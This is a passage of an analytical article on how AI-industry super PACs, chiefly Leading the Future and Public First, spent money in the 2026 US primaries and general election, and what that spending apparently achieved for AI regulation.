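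Sledge's figure of $21.3 million also covers the two networks and matches Citation Needed's apart from rounding. Rogelberg's figure also includes smaller groups that supported Bores, such as You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. The gap between the two trackers is harder to explain, because both figures date from months after the primary. One tracker may have missed some reports, or the other may have counted amended reports twice. By every count, the AI groups that supported Bores far outspent those that opposed him.

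Bores lost anyway, coming second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told supporters that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies, and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that Lasher had already co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers.

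Leading the Future's $8 million probably did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has a stake in that explanation, and Bores also had $19 million of support from other AI groups. Because the backlash and that support came at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each helped him.

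### What each side bought

Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, an author of a state AI law, but a co-sponsor of the same law won the congressional seat. The two men would probably vote alike on most AI bills. But a bill also needs a member of Congress who will spend years working on it, and Bores knew the subject better than almost any other candidate. If his defeat helped the industry, it was more likely by removing a future sponsor of AI bills than by changing a vote.

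In Kovacevich's view, Public First wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and it failed. But it did show other politicians that someone would spend heavily to defend them. That may matter to a legislator considering a bill, though less than a victory would have.

Its money may have made more difference in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million on advertising in March to help Representative Valerie Foushee keep her seat. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) put her lead at little more than 1,000 votes, and she won the nomination. The advertising could have changed the result in a race that close, though so could many other things.

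Elsewhere the networks chose different kinds of races. Irwin writes in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was claiming "sure-fire winners as its own" while Public First took more risks. After the New York primary, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had no result yet. Public First had lost one race out of 11, the one it backed Bores in. Like Fairshake's record, these results are weak evidence of influence if many of the winners were safe.

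The industry also gave money directly to politicians who hardly needed it. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 in contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Donors who give both leaders nearly the same amount are probably seeking a hearing from whoever wins, rather than trying to influence who wins.

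It is also hard to know what Public First will get from some of the Republicans it supports. Irwin reports that one of them, Texas candidate Alex Mealer, used her website to promote American dominance in critical technology. A Public First representative said that Mealer and another Texas candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, had expressed strong views on AI in private. Because voters hadn't heard those views, they couldn't hold the candidates to them.

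### The general election

Both networks spent far less in the fall. Sledge calculated that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

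Leading the Future's committees spent millions on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Stan put the total at $4.8 million just after the election, and Citation Needed put it at $5.2 million in December. About half came from Building the Future, a committee the network set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. According to Transformer, that committee spent its entire $2.5 million on Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

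Public First's Republicans also did badly. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. These losses matter because Public First had spent about $7 million supporting the Republicans listed in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, but less than $3 million supporting Democrats other than Bores. One Republican who won, Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, had also received far more help from the crypto industry.

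Democrats won control of Congress that night, which explains these losses better than voters' views on AI do. If voters had been punishing candidates for supporting the industry, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Leading the Future had more to lose from Democratic gains because it had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own losses make that claim hard to accept.

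AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. Leading the Future and Public First account for about $64 million of that, and other groups spent the remaining $15 million or so. In late June, groups that favor safeguards led by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to the Transformer count that Rogelberg reports. Whether they finished ahead depends on who spent the remaining $15 million. If nearly all of it came from groups such as those that supported Bores, the pro-safeguard side spent slightly more than the industry's side.

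### Did the money frighten legislators?

Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending signals. Leading the Future signaled that it would target politicians who regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First signaled that it would support those politicians. The crypto industry had sent a similar warning with its 2024 campaign against Sherrod Brown.

But Leading the Future carried out its threat only once. Citation Needed records $8.2 million of spending against candidates, essentially all of it against Bores. In the other 49 or so races, the network reported only spending in support of candidates. In October it had enough money left to attack several more legislators who had written AI bills, but chose not to. Politicians could reasonably conclude that the group no longer wanted such fights. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

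Legislators who had already committed to regulation didn't back down. A month after Bores lost, the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations, the strictest proposal in any state. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate, won his June primary and promised to continue. Lasher's promise is similar evidence, though he was running in a district where Democrats had little reason to please the industry.

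However, these politicians are the least likely to be frightened. Deterrence would lead more cautious legislators not to introduce bills, and nobody has counted the bills they held back. The next Congress will allow a better test. If members whom Leading the Future supported vote for preemption more often than similar members it ignored, the money may have helped, although the network probably also chose people who already agreed with it.

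### Did rival money cancel it out?

The two networks rarely competed in the same race. Kovacevich said in June that the New York primary was the only one where both sides had fought each other. Leading the Future spent in about 50 federal races and Public First in fewer than 20. Money spent in separate races, such as Foushee's in North Carolina and Graham's in South Carolina, could not cancel out.

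In New York, where both AI networks spent on the same race, Public First's side spent about twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate, Bores, still lost. The spending may have offset the attacks on him, because he might have done much worse without it. But equal sums don't necessarily have equal effects, and comparing only the two networks' totals leaves out Bloomberg, the donor who may have mattered most. He gave $10 million to support Lasher, more than Leading the Future's total spending against Bores.

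Public First could more easily counter the threat of attack spending than its effect on votes. In 2025, a legislator who had written an AI bill and feared an $8 million attack had no obvious protector. After June 2026, that legislator had seen allies answer such an attack with $15 million or more. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, promised that no official who supports safeguards would "stand alone". The promise is credible only while donors keep paying. Public First's three super PACs had less than $2 million in cash at the end of September, while Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million.

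### Did the fight make AI regulation more prominent?

Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thinks the spending drew more attention to AI. This is probably true of his own race. Reporters across the country covered a local primary because two groups of AI executives and investors were fighting over it, and nearly all of them explained the law he had written.

The advertisements did less to publicize the debate over AI regulation. NBC News found that the networks' first advertisements in Texas and North Carolina didn't mention AI, so voters couldn't have learned about the debate from them.

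Critics of the industry made the money an issue instead. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organizers of a ChatGPT boycott, brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. It also published a tracker of those who had taken it. The Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers, also campaigned against attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It had only about $400,000 at midyear, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, but such criticism can make a large donation less useful to the candidate it supports.

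Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The survey can't show how much of that gain came from campaign spending. People were also worried about their jobs, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the anger in key races to data centers. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes are strong evidence that AI had become a political issue, but a voter who opposes a data center because of electricity bills may have no opinion about who should audit an AI model.
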